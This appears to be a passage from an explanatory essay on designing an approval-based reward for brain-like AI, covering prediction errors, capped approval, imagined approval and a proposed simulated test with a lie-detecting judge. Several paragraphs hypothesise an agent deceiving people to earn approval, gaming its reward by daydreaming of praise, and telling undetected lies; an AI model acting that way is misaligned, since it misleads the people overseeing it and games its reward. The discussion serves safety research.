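The second reward also does little to discourage bad work. If the agent botches the first job and gets a 3, it loses 5 points under the first reward. Under the second, it loses them at first but gains them back later, because Tom's 8s are then more surprising. And if the agent expects a 5 from every new person, doing one job each for 100 strangers earns 300 points instead of 15, so the agent does best to leave Tom as soon as he reliably likes its work.

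The likely mistake is to confuse the reward with the learning signal. A reinforcement learning program already subtracts the expected reward from the actual one to decide what to change. Once the agent correctly expects a reward of 8, it stops learning, but it still values the work at 8 and keeps doing it. If the builders also subtract the expectation inside the reward function, the learned value of pleasing Tom falls towards zero. Activity in the striatum that tracks prediction errors may be the brain's version of the learning signal, in which case using it as the reward would be a mistake.

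People may also find a rise in self-esteem rewarding in itself. A faithful copy would then include part of the difference. Experimenters could test this by checking whether people still work to hear praise from someone whose praise they have come to fully expect.

Subtracting a fixed number doesn't cause the same problem. If 5 is subtracted from every rating, the totals are 300 and −200, and the gap is still 500. But the number matters if the agent can choose whether to deal with people. If a rating of 3 is worth −2 and being alone is worth 0, the agent will avoid its critics. If the same rating is worth +3, it will seek them out. We can't infer the right number from human prediction errors, as the fitted models showed.

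A third option is to reward approval only up to a certain level. The original sociometer theory proposes a minimum level of acceptance, and praise stopped working as a reward for children who had just received plenty of it. An agent with such a limit would have less reason to keep increasing people's approval of it, though it might still deceive them to reach the limit.

### Whether imagined approval pays

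If only real approval is rewarding, the agent has little reason to behave well when nobody will find out. Byrnes thinks people behave well in private partly because they imagine how they would look to others, and that pride comes from the same imagining. But if imagined approval is too rewarding, the agent can daydream about praise instead of doing the work. For example, if real praise gives a reward of 10 and takes an hour to get, while an imagined compliment gives 0.1 and takes a second, an hour of daydreaming would give 360, compared with 10 for an hour of work.

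Experience might not correct this, because in Byrnes's account predictors learn little or nothing from imagined scenes. A daydream of applause could therefore stay rewarding even if no applause ever followed. Builders might reward the agent only for imagining scenes it considers likely, given what it has actually done. That would still reward an undetected lie, unless the imagined judge knew everything the agent knew.

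The human evidence here is indirect. The ventral striatum responds while people wait for a smile, but they are expecting a real one. Leary's observation that public events affect self-esteem more than private ones suggests that imagined judgement affects it less than real judgement, but doesn't show how much less. No experiment described so far measured how hard people will work for approval they know will never come.

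### Has anyone built one?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an agent with Byrnes's Approval Reward, even a small simulated one. Companies do train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is loosely a reward for approval. But those ratings come from outside the program, whereas Byrnes's reward depends on what the agent thinks a person feels about it, so the agent can receive it even when no one has rated anything.

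Researchers could test parts of the proposal without a complete brain-like AGI. They could put a simple learning agent in a simulated world with a judge who detects only some of its lies, reward the agent according to its own estimate of the judge's approval, and see whether it learns to be honest or only to seem honest. They could then vary how many lies the judge catches and whether the agent is rewarded for approval it only imagines. Success in this simulation would be weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, but if the agent learned to deceive even a simple judge, the builders would know that this version of the reward was unsafe.
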